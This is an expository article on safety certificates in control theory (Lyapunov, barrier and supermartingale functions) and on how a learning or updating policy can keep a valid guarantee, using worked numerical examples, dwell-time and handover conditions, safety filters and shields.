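# Keeping a safety certificate valid while the certified policy learns or modifies itself

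## What does an invariance certificate prove, and what does a policy change undo?

An invariance certificate is a mathematical function which proves that a controlled system, such as a drone or a warehouse robot, will stay inside a set of safe states. The idea comes from control theory, the engineering of steering machines and processes. The oldest kind of certificate, the Lyapunov function, dates back more than a century, and for most of that time engineers had to design each one by hand. More recently, researchers have learned to compute certificates automatically, often by training a neural network to serve as the certificate. This makes it feasible to prove safety for controllers that are themselves neural networks.

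The proof covers one controller acting in one modelled environment. If an engineer certifies a robot's controller and it then trains on new data, the proof is still valid for the old controller but doesn't cover the updated one. There are several ways to keep or renew the guarantee, all of which depend on which part of the original proof a change can break. The problem is harder when an AI system modifies its own code or learning procedure.

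### The closed loop

The *state* $x$ is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, for example a robot's position and speed. The *action* $u$ is what the controller does next. The *dynamics* $f$ are the rule by which the environment produces the next state, $x^+ = f(x,u)$, and the *policy* $\pi$ is the rule by which the controller chooses its action from the current state, $u = \pi(x)$. Putting the policy into the dynamics gives the *closed loop*:

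$$x^+ = f(x, \pi(x))$$

A closed loop leaves no choices open, so its starting state determines its whole future or, if the system is noisy, the probabilities of its possible futures. Certificates are statements about closed loops, so they depend on the policy and the environment together.

A set of states is *invariant* if the closed loop never leaves it once inside. Checking a single step from every state in the set is enough, because if each step ends in the set, the next one must too. If an invariant set contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the closed loop never reaches an unsafe state. Such a set is hard to find because the state space usually has infinitely many points and simulations can't run forever. A certificate gets around this by assigning a number to each state and defining the invariant set as the states whose number is at or below some level.

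### Lyapunov functions, barriers and supermartingales

A *Lyapunov function* $V$ works like a measure of energy in a system that never gains any. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, give the conditions for a system that moves in steps and should settle at $x = 0$:

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \text{ for } x \neq 0, \qquad V(f(x,\pi(x))) \le V(x)$$

The last condition applies at every step, so $V$ never exceeds its starting value. Every set of the form $V(x) \le \beta$ is therefore invariant, and a system that starts near zero stays near zero, which is called *stability*. If the inequality is strict away from zero, the state also converges to zero.

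A *barrier certificate* $B$ drops the demand that the system settle anywhere. It proves only that a system starting in a set $X_0$ never enters an unsafe set $X_u$. Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, brought the method to safety verification, and its attraction was that nobody had to compute which states the system can reach. In discrete time there are three conditions, with a constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

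- Initial condition: $B(x) \le 0$ for every $x$ in $X_0$.
- Separation condition: $B(x) > 0$ for every $x$ in $X_u$.
- Decrease condition: $B(f(x,\pi(x))) \le \lambda B(x)$ for every $x$ outside $X_u$.

A state with $B \le 0$ can only lead to another state with $B \le 0$, and all unsafe states have $B > 0$, so a trajectory that starts with $B \le 0$ never reaches an unsafe state. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) points out that every Lyapunov function $V$ yields a family of barrier functions, since $V - \beta$ is a barrier function for any suitable level $\beta$.

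For systems that move continuously, the main theorem of Prajna and Jadbabaie requires only that $B$ not increase on the border, where $B(x) = 0$. Taken literally, that is too weak. For example, let $B(x) = x^3$ for a point that starts at $-1$, moves right at constant speed, and must not reach $1$. The rate of change of $B$ is exactly zero at the border $x = 0$, so all the conditions hold, but the point still crosses the border and reaches $1$. Requiring $B$ to strictly decrease on the border fixes this, and so does requiring that $B$ not increase anywhere, which the same paper gives as a second version.

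With random disturbances, certainty is often out of reach. A *supermartingale certificate* bounds the probability of an accident instead, an approach that *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) set out early on. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, state the conditions for policies in the form of neural networks. The function must be non-negative everywhere, at most some $\epsilon$ on the starting states and at least 1 on the unsafe states. Outside the unsafe set it must also satisfy

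$$\mathbb{E}[B(x^+)] \le B(x),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the noise and $x^+$ is the next state under $\pi$. The probability of ever reaching the unsafe set from $x_0$ is then at most $B(x_0)$.

This follows from Ville's inequality. Suppose the system reaches the unsafe set with probability $p$, and we freeze $B$ when it does. The average of $B$ is then eventually at least $p$, because $B$ is at least 1 on runs that reach the unsafe set and never negative on the rest. But the average never rises above $B(x_0)$, so $p \le B(x_0)$.

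That bound has no time limit, so it is an *indefinite-horizon guarantee*. It requires that the average not rise at all. If the average may rise by a small amount $c$ at each step, Zhi and colleagues show that the bound on the probability of failure within $T$ steps becomes $B(x_0) + cT$, which eventually exceeds 1 and so no longer limits that probability.

### Where the policy enters

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) sorts the conditions of all such certificates into two types. Domain-bound conditions restrict the values that the function may take on a given set of states. Expected-decrease conditions restrict how its value may change, on average, in one step. The initial and separation conditions belong to the first type, as do the requirements that $V$ be zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. Checking these doesn't require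 knowing what the controller does, because $\pi$ appears only in the decrease condition, inside $f(x, \pi(x))$.

A policy update can therefore break only the decrease condition, and only at states where the new policy acts differently from the old one. For a neural network this restriction helps little, because changing one weight can shift the action almost everywhere. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling, 2025) points out that, for machine-learning models in general, even benign parameter updates can have unintended consequences, and the usual heuristics for limiting them cannot certify that the updated model still meets its specification.

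Retraining the certificate does not by itself restore the proof. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) warns that learned certificates are not guaranteed to satisfy their own conditions. The method of Zhi and colleagues therefore alternates between two programs. One trains a neural network to satisfy the conditions on a finite sample of states. The other checks the conditions over the whole state space and returns any counterexamples for further training. This repeats until a candidate passes or time runs out.

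### A worked example

Take a system with a single number as its state and dynamics $x^+ = 1.2x + u$. Left alone, the state grows by 20% per step. The safe set is $|x| \le 1$, the policy is $u = -kx$ for some constant $k$, and the certificate is $V(x) = x^2$ (or, as a barrier, $x^2 - 1$). The closed loop is

$$x^+ = (1.2 - k)\,x, \qquad V(x^+) = (1.2 - k)^2\, V(x).$$

The decrease condition holds exactly when $|1.2 - k| \le 1$, that is, for $k$ between 0.2 and 2.2. At the two endpoints the state's size stays constant, and strictly between them it shrinks towards zero. With $k = 1$, it shrinks to a fifth of its previous size at every step.

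Now suppose that a learning algorithm, perhaps trying to save energy, lowers $k$ from 1 to 0.1. The closed loop becomes $x^+ = 1.1x$. From $x = 0.5$, the state reaches about 0.97 after seven steps and 1.07 after eight, which is outside the safe set. Checking only whether $|x| \le 1$ would reveal nothing wrong until then, whereas $V$ rises at the first step, from 0.25 to about 0.30. From $x = 0.01$, the system would pass a 48-step test and fail at step 49.

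The size of an update is a poor guide to whether it invalidates the certificate. Changing $k$ from 1 to 2 keeps the certificate valid, while the much smaller change from 0.25 to 0.15 invalidates it. The policy still has room to learn, because at each state a range of actions satisfies the decrease condition. Policies that stay within this range share one certificate, which matters because switching between policies that are each safe under a different certificate can be unsafe.

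Noise can easily break the guarantee that the system stays safe forever. Keep $k = 1$ and add a random shock at each step, so that $x^+ = 0.2x + w$. If the shocks never exceed 0.8 in size, the safe set is still invariant. If they follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.01, they have no maximum size, so the system will eventually leave the safe set with probability one. The average of $x^2$ can now rise by up to $0.0001$ per step, so from $x = 0.5$ the bound on the probability of failure within $T$ steps is $0.25 + 0.0001\,T$. This bound is 35% after 1,000 steps and reaches 100% after 7,500, when it no longer tells us anything. A certificate's bound can be valid but far above the true probability, as it is here, since leaving the safe set would take a single shock of at least 80 standard deviations.

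### Changes to the policy, the dynamics and the unsafe set

A certificate can also become invalid when the dynamics change but the policy does not. In the example, if the growth factor rises from 1.2 to 2.1 and $k$ remains at 1, the closed loop is again $x^+ = 1.1x$. The certificate depends only on the difference between the growth factor and $k$, so it fails in the same way. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) describes a warehouse robot whose certificate guarantees a probability of at least 0.88 that it gets from one room to the next without hitting a wall. If water spills on the floor, the same motor commands may take the robot somewhere else. The certificate then needs a new check before anyone can rely on it, even if the spill affects only a known part of the building.

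The unsafe set can change too. Suppose an obstacle in the scalar example occupies all states between 0.05 and 0.15. With $k = 1$ the decrease condition still holds, but the first step from 0.5 lands on 0.1, inside the obstacle. The separation condition fails because $x^2 - 1$ is negative there. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*. They note that often the certificate does not exclude the new obstacle and the policy has not been trained to avoid it. If the policy is changed to avoid the obstacle, the decrease condition has to be checked again as well.

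A policy change can be checked before it takes effect, because the developer (or the learning system) knows when an update is coming. The other two kinds of change, such as a spill or an obstacle, arrive without warning.

A system can fail the check and still be safe. Giacobbe and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves towards a target in steps of 0.01 but slips back by the same distance a quarter of the time. Its distance to the target shrinks by 0.005 per step on average, and the certificate is that distance, with 0.005 as the required rate of decrease. If a hill in the way makes slipping more likely, even the slightest slope violates the condition. But on a gentle slope the robot still makes progress on average (for example, 0.003 per step at the steepest point), and a certificate using the same distance with a lower required rate would prove that it arrives. A procedure that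 rejects every update that breaks the current certificate will therefore reject some harmless ones.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes this pattern of proof for AI systems in general. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, and the *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks the AI system, or its output, against the specification and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. For a barrier certificate, the world model is the dynamics $f$, the specification is to avoid $X_u$, and the verifier is whatever program checks the certificate's three conditions.

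The guarantee is relative to the world model, so a policy certified safe for ever in the model may not stay safe for ever in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$, this lower bound is about 37% after 1,000 steps, and it tends to zero as $n$ grows.

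The proposal allows any method of developing the AI system, and one of its example applications is a household robot that keeps learning in the home. Each update puts the robot's last verification out of date. One option in the paper is to deploy a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again, shut down, or switch to a safe mode. Shorter periods also make the proof easier because it has to cover less time, but the guarantee expires when the period ends. If the robot keeps learning during that period, the guarantee also depends on every update leaving the proof valid.

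## Can a sequence of certified policies be unsafe?

The household robot can reach an unsafe state even if it passes verification after every update, so that each policy it runs has a valid certificate. Each certificate covers a closed loop in which one policy runs forever, and none covers the change from one policy to the next.

Control theorists know this problem from *switched systems*, which switch between several rules of motion. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a car with a manual gearbox, whose response to the throttle depends on the gear. A controller that learns is also a switched system, and each update is a switch. *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems* (Liberzon, 2023) notes that it is easy to construct cases where every individual loop is stable but switching between them causes instability.

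### Two stable loops that diverge together

Take a state with two coordinates, $x = (x_1, x_2)$, and dynamics $x^+ = 0.5x + u$. Policy 1 adds twice the second coordinate to the first, and policy 2 adds twice the first coordinate to the second. The two closed loops are $x^+ = A_1 x$ and $x^+ = A_2 x$, with

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

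The eigenvalues of a matrix determine how fast the state grows or shrinks per step in the long run. Here they are all 0.5, so each loop is stable. From $(0, 1)$, policy 1 takes the state to $(2, 0.5)$, $(2, 0.25)$, $(1.5, 0.125)$ and $(1, 0.0625)$, and the state then keeps shrinking towards zero. Policy 2 does the same with the coordinates swapped.

Now alternate the two, starting with policy 1. The state goes from $(0, 1)$ to $(2, 0.5)$, $(1, 4.25)$, $(9, 2.125)$ and $(4.5, 19.06)$. Every two steps multiply it by

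$$A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 4.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose larger eigenvalue is $(4.5 + \sqrt{20})/2 \approx 4.49$. In the worst direction, the state grows by that factor every two steps, or by about 2.12 per step. No other order of the two policies does worse in the long run, because neither matrix can stretch a vector by more than 2.12 in one step.

The divergence comes from temporary growth. Policy 1 turns a large $x_2$ into a larger $x_1$, which would die away if policy 1 stayed in charge. But policy 2 takes over immediately and turns the large $x_1$ into an even larger $x_2$. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, describe this kind of divergence as a failure to absorb the energy that frequent switching adds. They also note that careful switching between unstable loops can produce a stable system.

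### One certificate for every policy

The most direct remedy is a *common Lyapunov function*, a single $V$ that decreases under every policy the system might use:

$$V(A_i x) < V(x) \quad \text{for every policy } i \text{ and every } x \neq 0.$$

The order and timing of the updates then don't matter, since $V$ falls at every step whichever policy is running. In the scalar example, $x^2$ serves as $V$ for every $k$ strictly between 0.2 and 2.2, so a learner could change $k$ at every step within that range. With infinitely many policies, Liberzon also requires $V$ to fall at some minimum rate under all of them, because otherwise the decreases could become so small that the state never reaches zero. Invariance doesn't require a minimum rate, because $V$ only has to avoid rising.

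Policies 1 and 2 have no common Lyapunov function. If they had one, it would prove the alternating loop stable.

Liberzon also explains a converse result, that if a system is stable under all switching, with one bound that holds for every switching pattern, then a common Lyapunov function must exist. That function can be hard to find. Engineers usually search among quadratic functions, whose level sets are ellipses, because efficient numerical methods exist for that search. But Lin and Antsaklis give a pair of linear loops that is stable under arbitrary switching and has no common quadratic Lyapunov function, only a more complicated piecewise one. For discrete-time linear systems, *On Path-Complete Lyapunov Functions* (2017) notes that stability under arbitrary switching is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can determine it in every case.

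One easy case is when the matrices commute, meaning that $A_i A_j = A_j A_i$. The order of the policies then doesn't affect where the state ends up, so with two policies we can group all the steps under one policy first and all the steps under the other afterwards. At least one of the two runs for an unlimited time and drives the state to zero. Liberzon describes how to build a common quadratic function for such a family by solving one equation per policy in sequence. However, there is no particular reason to expect policies from a learning algorithm to commute, and policies 1 and 2 do not.

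### Waiting between updates

If temporary growth is the problem, a system can avoid it by waiting for the growth to die away before it switches again. Suppose that each policy $i$ has its own Lyapunov function $V_i$, and that two constants, $\rho < 1$ and $\mu \ge 1$, satisfy

$$V_i(A_i x) \le \rho\, V_i(x), \qquad V_j(x) \le \mu\, V_i(x)$$

for all policies $i$ and $j$ and all states $x$. Here $\rho$ measures how fast each certificate decreases, and $\mu$ measures how much two certificates can disagree about the same state. If policy $i$ runs for $N$ steps, $V_i$ shrinks at least to $\rho^N$ times its starting value. Replacing $V_i$ with $V_j$ then raises the number by a factor of at most $\mu$. Between the start of one policy and the start of the next, the certificate value therefore changes by a factor of at most $\mu \rho^N$, which is no more than 1 when

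$$N \ge \frac{\ln \mu}{\ln (1/\rho)}.$$

This minimum wait is the *dwell time*. If $N$ is strictly above the threshold, the state also converges to zero.

For the two policies above, take $V_1 = x_1^2 + 64x_2^2$ and $V_2 = 64x_1^2 + x_2^2$. Each falls to at most 41% of its value per step under its own policy, and they differ by a factor of at most 64. The formula gives 4.7, so waiting five steps between switches is enough. Four steps are too few, because alternating policies every four steps makes the state grow by 0.8% every eight steps in the worst direction. The wait given by the formula depends on the choice of certificates, and replacing 64 with 16 in both raises it to seven steps. Finding certificates that give the shortest provable wait is an active research area. *Minimum Average Dwell-Time Computations via Continuous Piecewise Quadratic Lyapunov Functions* (Andersen and Hafstein,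 2026) does this by linear programming.

In 1999 Hespanha and Morse relaxed the rule in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* so that a system may sometimes switch faster. They require only that it switch at most $N_0 + t/\tau$ times in any period of length $t$, where $\tau$ is the *average dwell time* and $N_0$ allows for bursts. In continuous time they assume that each $V_i$ decays at a rate of at least $2\lambda_0$ and prove that a long enough average dwell time always exists. The same calculation as before puts the threshold at $\ln\mu/(2\lambda_0)$.

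A burst of switches can multiply the certificate value by up to $\mu^{N_0}$ before the decay offsets the increase, so the state may leave the safe set even if it eventually converges. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) also shows by counterexample that a wait between switches that guarantees stability when enforced as a strict minimum may not guarantee it when enforced only as an average.

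Waiting also assumes that the current policy is stable. Hespanha and Morse consider a supervisor that chooses among candidate controllers for a partly known process. If the process is nonlinear, keeping a bad candidate in use for a fixed time may let the state diverge to infinity. Their supervisor switches only when another candidate's recent prediction error is smaller than the current one's by a factor of at least $1 + h$. With $m$ candidates, this gives an average dwell time of $\ln(1+h)/(2\lambda m)$, where $\lambda$ sets how quickly old errors fade from the comparison. This works for a fixed list of controllers, but a learning algorithm can keep producing new policies, and the guaranteed average dwell time shrinks to zero as $m$ grows.

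A learner can update at every step if its certificates change slowly enough. *Online Linear Quadratic Control* (Cohen, Hassidim and colleagues, 2018) gives such a condition for linear systems. Each policy comes with a matrix $H_t$, and we can read $V_t(x) = \lVert H_t^{-1}x \rVert$ as its certificate. Without noise, the condition ensures that $V_t$ falls by at least a fraction $\gamma$ per step and that the next certificate exceeds it by at most a fraction $\gamma/2$. Since $(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma/2)$ is below $1-\gamma/2$, the certificate value still falls by more than a fraction $\gamma/2$ per step when the policy changes. The paper shows that a version of gradient descent, which changes the policy a little at a time, satisfies the condition.

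*Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators Efficiently with only $\sqrt{T}$ Regret* (Cohen, Koren and Mansour, 2019) uses the same condition for a learner that must also estimate the dynamics. It bounds the size of the state by a multiple of its initial size that shrinks over time, plus a constant times the largest disturbance so far. With Gaussian noise the largest disturbance keeps growing slowly, so this bound controls the state over a run of fixed length but doesn't keep it in one bounded set forever.

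### Comparing certificates at the moment of the update

A dwell time has to be long enough for the worst possible state, so a system that can observe its actual state may be able to update much sooner. The method of *multiple Lyapunov functions* compares certificate values at the states where the switches happen. *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) proved a version for finitely many modes (here, policies). Whenever the system returns to policy $i$, $V_i$ must be lower than it was when the system last left policy $i$. While other policies run, $V_i$ may rise and fall freely. *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems* (Branicky, 1998) developed these tools further.

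This condition suits a gearbox better than a learner, because a learner may never return to exactly the same policy. The condition can't reject a policy's first use, because there is no earlier value to compare with. If we altered policies 1 and 2 very slightly at every step, so that no policy repeated, the condition would never reject anything and the state would still diverge.

Lin and Antsaklis state a stricter version that compares the new certificate with the one it replaces. When policy $j$ takes over from policy $i$ at state $x$, it requires

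$$V_j(x) \le V_i(x).$$

This is the *handover condition*. Lin and Antsaklis call it quite conservative, since it rules out many harmless switches, but it applies even if no policy is ever reused. The certificates do have to share a scale, because dividing $V_j$ by 1,000 leaves it a valid Lyapunov function but makes the inequality much easier to satisfy. This does no harm for a finite list of policies, because the scales can't shrink indefinitely, but for an endless sequence every certificate has to stay above one fixed function, such as a multiple of $\lVert x \rVert^2$.

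With barrier certificates and no noise, the requirement is weaker. When the policy is updated, the state must lie in the new policy's invariant set, so $B_{\text{new}}(x) \le 0$ is enough, even if $B_{\text{new}}(x)$ is larger than $B_{\text{old}}(x)$.

Suppose the safe set in the two-coordinate example is the square where both coordinates are at most 1 in absolute value. The sets $V_1 \le 1$ and $V_2 \le 1$, a wide ellipse and a tall one, both fit inside the square, and each is invariant under its own policy. At $x = (0.9, 0.05)$, policy 1 is safe because $V_1 = 0.97$. But $V_2$ is about 52, and if the system switches to policy 2 here, the next state has $x_2 = 1.825$, which is outside the square. If policy 1 runs for four more steps first, the state reaches about $(0.106, 0.003)$, where $V_2 = 0.72$, and the system can switch safely.

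The check only requires evaluating one function once. If it fails, the system can keep the old policy, which is still safe, and try again at the next step. A strict dwell time of five steps achieves the same result without checking the state, because $64 \times 0.41^5 \approx 0.74$, so a system that starts in one ellipse must be in the other after five steps.

### Updates under random disturbances

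With unbounded noise, the new certificate's value at the state matters, as well as whether the state lies in some set, because that value is the new bound on the risk.

Number the policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots$ and their supermartingale certificates $B_0, B_1, \dots$, all for the same unsafe set. Suppose the handover condition $B_{i+1}(x) \le B_i(x)$ holds at the state where each update happens. Let $M_t$ be the value, at time $t$, of whichever certificate belongs to the current policy. For a step that ends with an update,

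$$\mathbb{E}[B_{i+1}(x_{t+1}) \mid \text{history}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[B_i(x_{t+1}) \mid \text{history}] \;\le\; B_i(x_t).$$

The first inequality is the handover condition, and the second is the old certificate's decrease condition. For a step without an update, only the second is needed. So $M_t$ never rises on average, even though the function behind it keeps changing. It is non-negative and reaches at least 1 if the system becomes unsafe, so Ville's inequality applies to the whole sequence as it did to a single certificate:

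$$P(\text{the system ever becomes unsafe}) \le B_0(x_0).$$

This bound doesn't depend on the number of updates. A system that starts at 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of ever becoming unsafe, even if it updates indefinitely.

If the handover condition fails, each new certificate still gives a bound from the moment it takes over. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) uses this kind of restart in a proof about a single policy, where it reapplies the bound at a random time. For a sequence of policies, though, the separate bounds add up. If each of a hundred policies starts with a risk bound of 0.01, the total is 1, which guarantees nothing. Multiplying the survival probabilities gives a slightly better bound. If the risk under each policy is at most 1% whatever happened before, the system survives all hundred with probability at least $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, but this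 bound still tends to zero as the updates continue.

A system that breaks the handover condition only slightly loses only slightly, because just the increases count:

$$P(\text{ever unsafe}) \le B_0(x_0) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \max\big(0,\; B_{i+1}(x_{T_i}) - B_i(x_{T_i})\big)\Big],$$

where $T_i$ is the time at which $\pi_{i+1}$ takes over from $\pi_i$. A developer could set a lifetime allowance of 0.04 for these increases and reject any update that would exceed it. Starting from 0.01, the total risk would then stay at or below 5% for ever.

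The derivation allows updates to depend on anything that has already happened, including the current state and all the training data so far, but not on future noise. For example, suppose a disturbance takes one of 100 equally likely values, and policy $k$ crashes only if the value is $k$. Each policy has a 1% risk of crashing, but someone who knew the value in advance could always pick the policy that crashes. An ordinary learner has no access to future noise, but a simulated test could break the assumption if it reused the random numbers that generate the disturbances in the trial.

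*Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Anand, Jagtap and Zamani, 2021) proves related bounds for continuous-time systems. If all the policies share one certificate, the bound holds for any of the switching patterns the paper considers. If each policy has its own certificate, the paper assumes that switches happen at random, independently of the noise, and at known rates that may depend on the state. The decrease condition then includes the average change in certificate value caused by switching, so some switches may raise the value as long as the ordinary decrease makes up for it. This is more flexible than requiring the handover condition at every switch, but a developer rarely knows the rates at which a learning algorithm will move from one policy to another.

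The stitched bound also assumes that every certificate is valid, but a test that approves updates will sometimes make mistakes. And it limits the probability of an accident over the whole future, calculated from the starting state. Suppose bad luck takes the system to a state where $B_i(x) = 0.3$. The handover condition would accept a new policy whose certificate is also 0.3 there. The original 1% bound is still correct as an average over all the ways the run could have gone, but from this state the chance of an accident may be as high as 30%.

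The condition can also block useful updates, because it compares bounds rather than true risks. A safer policy with a loose certificate may fail the condition if it would replace a riskier policy with a tight one. Some learning methods, such as policy iteration, avoid this problem because they can produce a new certificate that is no higher than the old one at any state. The condition also holds if the new policy satisfies the old certificate's decrease condition, since the system can then keep the same certificate.

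## Can the certificate stay fixed while the policy learns?

The simplest way to keep the same certificate through every update is to restrict actions instead of policies. An engineer works out which actions keep the certificate's conditions true in each state and lets the learner choose freely among them. The guarantee then covers every policy the learner could produce, so nobody has to check the updates.

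### The any-policy theorem

Take a barrier certificate $B$ and let $S$ be the set of states where $B(x) \le 0$. The *admissible actions* at a state $x$ are those that satisfy the decrease condition:

$$A(x) = \{\,u : B(f(x,u)) \le \lambda B(x)\,\}$$

As before, $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If every state in $S$ has at least one admissible action, a system that starts in $S$ and takes only admissible actions stays in $S$ forever. The argument is the same as for a single policy. If $x_t$ is in $S$, any admissible action gives $B(x_{t+1}) \le \lambda B(x_t) \le 0$, so $x_{t+1}$ is also in $S$.

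The policy $\pi$ doesn't appear in this proof, so the actions could come from a neural network that changes after every step, a random number generator or a person. The certificate covers the environment and the restriction, and neither changes when the policy learns.

With random disturbances and a supermartingale certificate $B$, an action is admissible when $\mathbb{E}[B(x^+)] \le B(x)$. If the learner takes only admissible actions, the earlier risk bound of $B(x_0)$ still holds, provided that its choices don't depend on future noise. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) similarly proves that any policy that meets a Lyapunov condition keeps the probability of becoming unsafe below a chosen threshold.

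Most of the difficulty is in ensuring that an admissible action always exists. Take the scalar system $x^+ = 1.2x + u$ with the safe set $|x| \le 1$, and suppose the motor limits $u$ to between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. From $x = 0.6$, the strongest correction leads to 0.62, and the state then keeps growing until it passes 1. States with $0.5 < |x| \le 1$ are safe for the moment, but no policy can keep them safe, so the certificate has to exclude them. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) calls a set *control invariant* if every state in it has a permitted action that keeps the system inside. Here the largest such set is $|x| \le 0.5$.

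### Invariance leaves more room than stability

If the motor has no limits, the learner can choose from a wide range of actions. At $x = 0.5$ the next state is $0.6 + u$, so any $u$ from $-1.6$ to $0.4$ keeps the system inside $|x| \le 1$. If we also use $x^2$ as a Lyapunov function and require that it not increase, $u$ must be between $-1.1$ and $-0.1$. This second range narrows near the target. At $x = 0.1$ the first range still has width 2 but the second has width 0.2, and at $x = 0$ the only action that satisfies the Lyapunov condition is $u = 0$, so the learner can't explore there.

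*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) explains that the Lyapunov condition is stricter than safety requires because it makes every level set of the function invariant, while safety requires this of only one. If the function's value has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, the system is not allowed to return to 0.5, even though 0.5 is safe.

With $B(x) = x^2 - 1$, the constant $\lambda$ lets an engineer choose any range of actions between these two extremes. At $x = 0.5$, setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the full range and $\lambda = 1$ gives the Lyapunov range. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value of $B$ may move at most halfway to zero in one step, which allows actions from about $-1.39$ to $0.19$. A low $\lambda$ gives the learner more freedom but lets it move the state straight to the edge of the safe set, where a small modelling error could push the state out.

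If the decrease condition also holds outside $S$ and $\lambda$ is below 1, a system pushed out of $S$ will return, because $B$ shrinks towards zero at every step. Ames and colleagues prove this for continuous time and consider it useful because real systems have noise and modelling errors. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that engineers often want the safe set as a whole to be stable in this way, as well as invariant.

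An early experiment measured the drawbacks of the stricter requirement. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards or penalties. They treated the learner as a black box and designed its actions so that each one either reaches a target set or lowers a Lyapunov function $L$ by at least $\Delta$. From a starting state $x$, the learner therefore reaches the target within $L(x)/\Delta$ steps, rounded up, whichever of these actions it chooses.

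One test used a simulated pendulum that had to swing up and balance. Its motor was too weak to lift it directly, so it had to gain energy by swinging back and forth. $L$ was the energy it still needed to reach the target of 2. In the most restricted design, the learner chose once per second between two control laws that both raised the energy. In the least restricted design, it could apply full torque in either direction or use a standard balancing controller.

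The restricted learner reached the goal in every trial, and its slowest test trial took 35.2 seconds. The least restricted learner failed in about half of its first ten test trials, even though each trial allowed 900 steps of up to a second. By the end of training, it averaged 18.7 seconds, compared with 21.0 for the restricted learner. The fastest strategy is to accelerate against the pendulum's motion to turn it around quickly. This temporarily lowers the energy, which the Lyapunov condition forbids.

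A third design suggests that much of this loss came from requiring constant progress. Its learner could only choose between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other, and the motor stopped adding energy once the total reached 2. The energy could therefore never exceed 2, an invariance guarantee that protects against dangerously fast motion. The learner averaged 19.5 seconds by the end, but it had no guarantee of reaching the top, and some of its test trials ran out of time.

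In a second task, with a simulated robot arm, the Lyapunov constraint raised the final average cost from 284 to 320 but reduced the highest cost in any single test trial from 244,510 to 2,412.

### Correcting one action at a time

Perkins and Barto built the restriction into the list of actions. Many learners can output any number, so engineers add a *safety filter*, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it isn't admissible. Ames and colleagues use the replacement closest to the proposal:

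$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad u \in A(x)$$

If the learner in the scalar example proposes $u = 0.6$ at $x = 0.5$, a filter with $\lambda = 0$ applies $0.4$ instead, and the state moves to 1 rather than 1.2. A *control barrier function* is a barrier function for which an admissible action exists at every state. In continuous time, if the action enters the dynamics linearly, as is common, the filter only has to solve a small quadratic program at each moment.

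The continuous-time theorem covers any controller that chooses admissible actions and is Lipschitz continuous, meaning roughly that a small change in the state never causes a disproportionate change in the action. A policy that changes only at separate moments can meet this condition between updates. Since the state doesn't jump when the policy changes, the guarantee carries over from one update to the next. Ames and colleagues also prove a converse. If some controller can keep a closed and bounded set invariant, then, under a mild smoothness condition, the function that defines the set is a control barrier function on it.

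A *shield* does the same job for systems with a finite number of (possibly simplified) states, and can enforce rules that span several steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time.

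They compute the shield by treating the environment as an opponent in a game. The environment chooses what happens next, within the limits of a coarse model, and the controller responds. An algorithm finds all the states from which the controller can obey the rules for ever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows exactly the actions certain to lead to another such state. For the tank, the game has 602 states and the computation takes less than a second. The shield doesn't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six.

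A shield can either list the allowed actions before the learner chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. In both cases, the shield and the environment together form an ordinary learning problem, so an algorithm that converges on such problems will still converge as long as the rule for choosing replacements stays fixed. In a driving simulation, a learner without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded learner never crashed and learned faster.

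### Backup controllers and backup plans

A certificate that covers only a small part of the safe states makes the filter intervene more often than necessary, but a large certified set can be hard to compute. Another option is to prove that one simple backup controller is safe and let the learner act as long as the backup could still take over.

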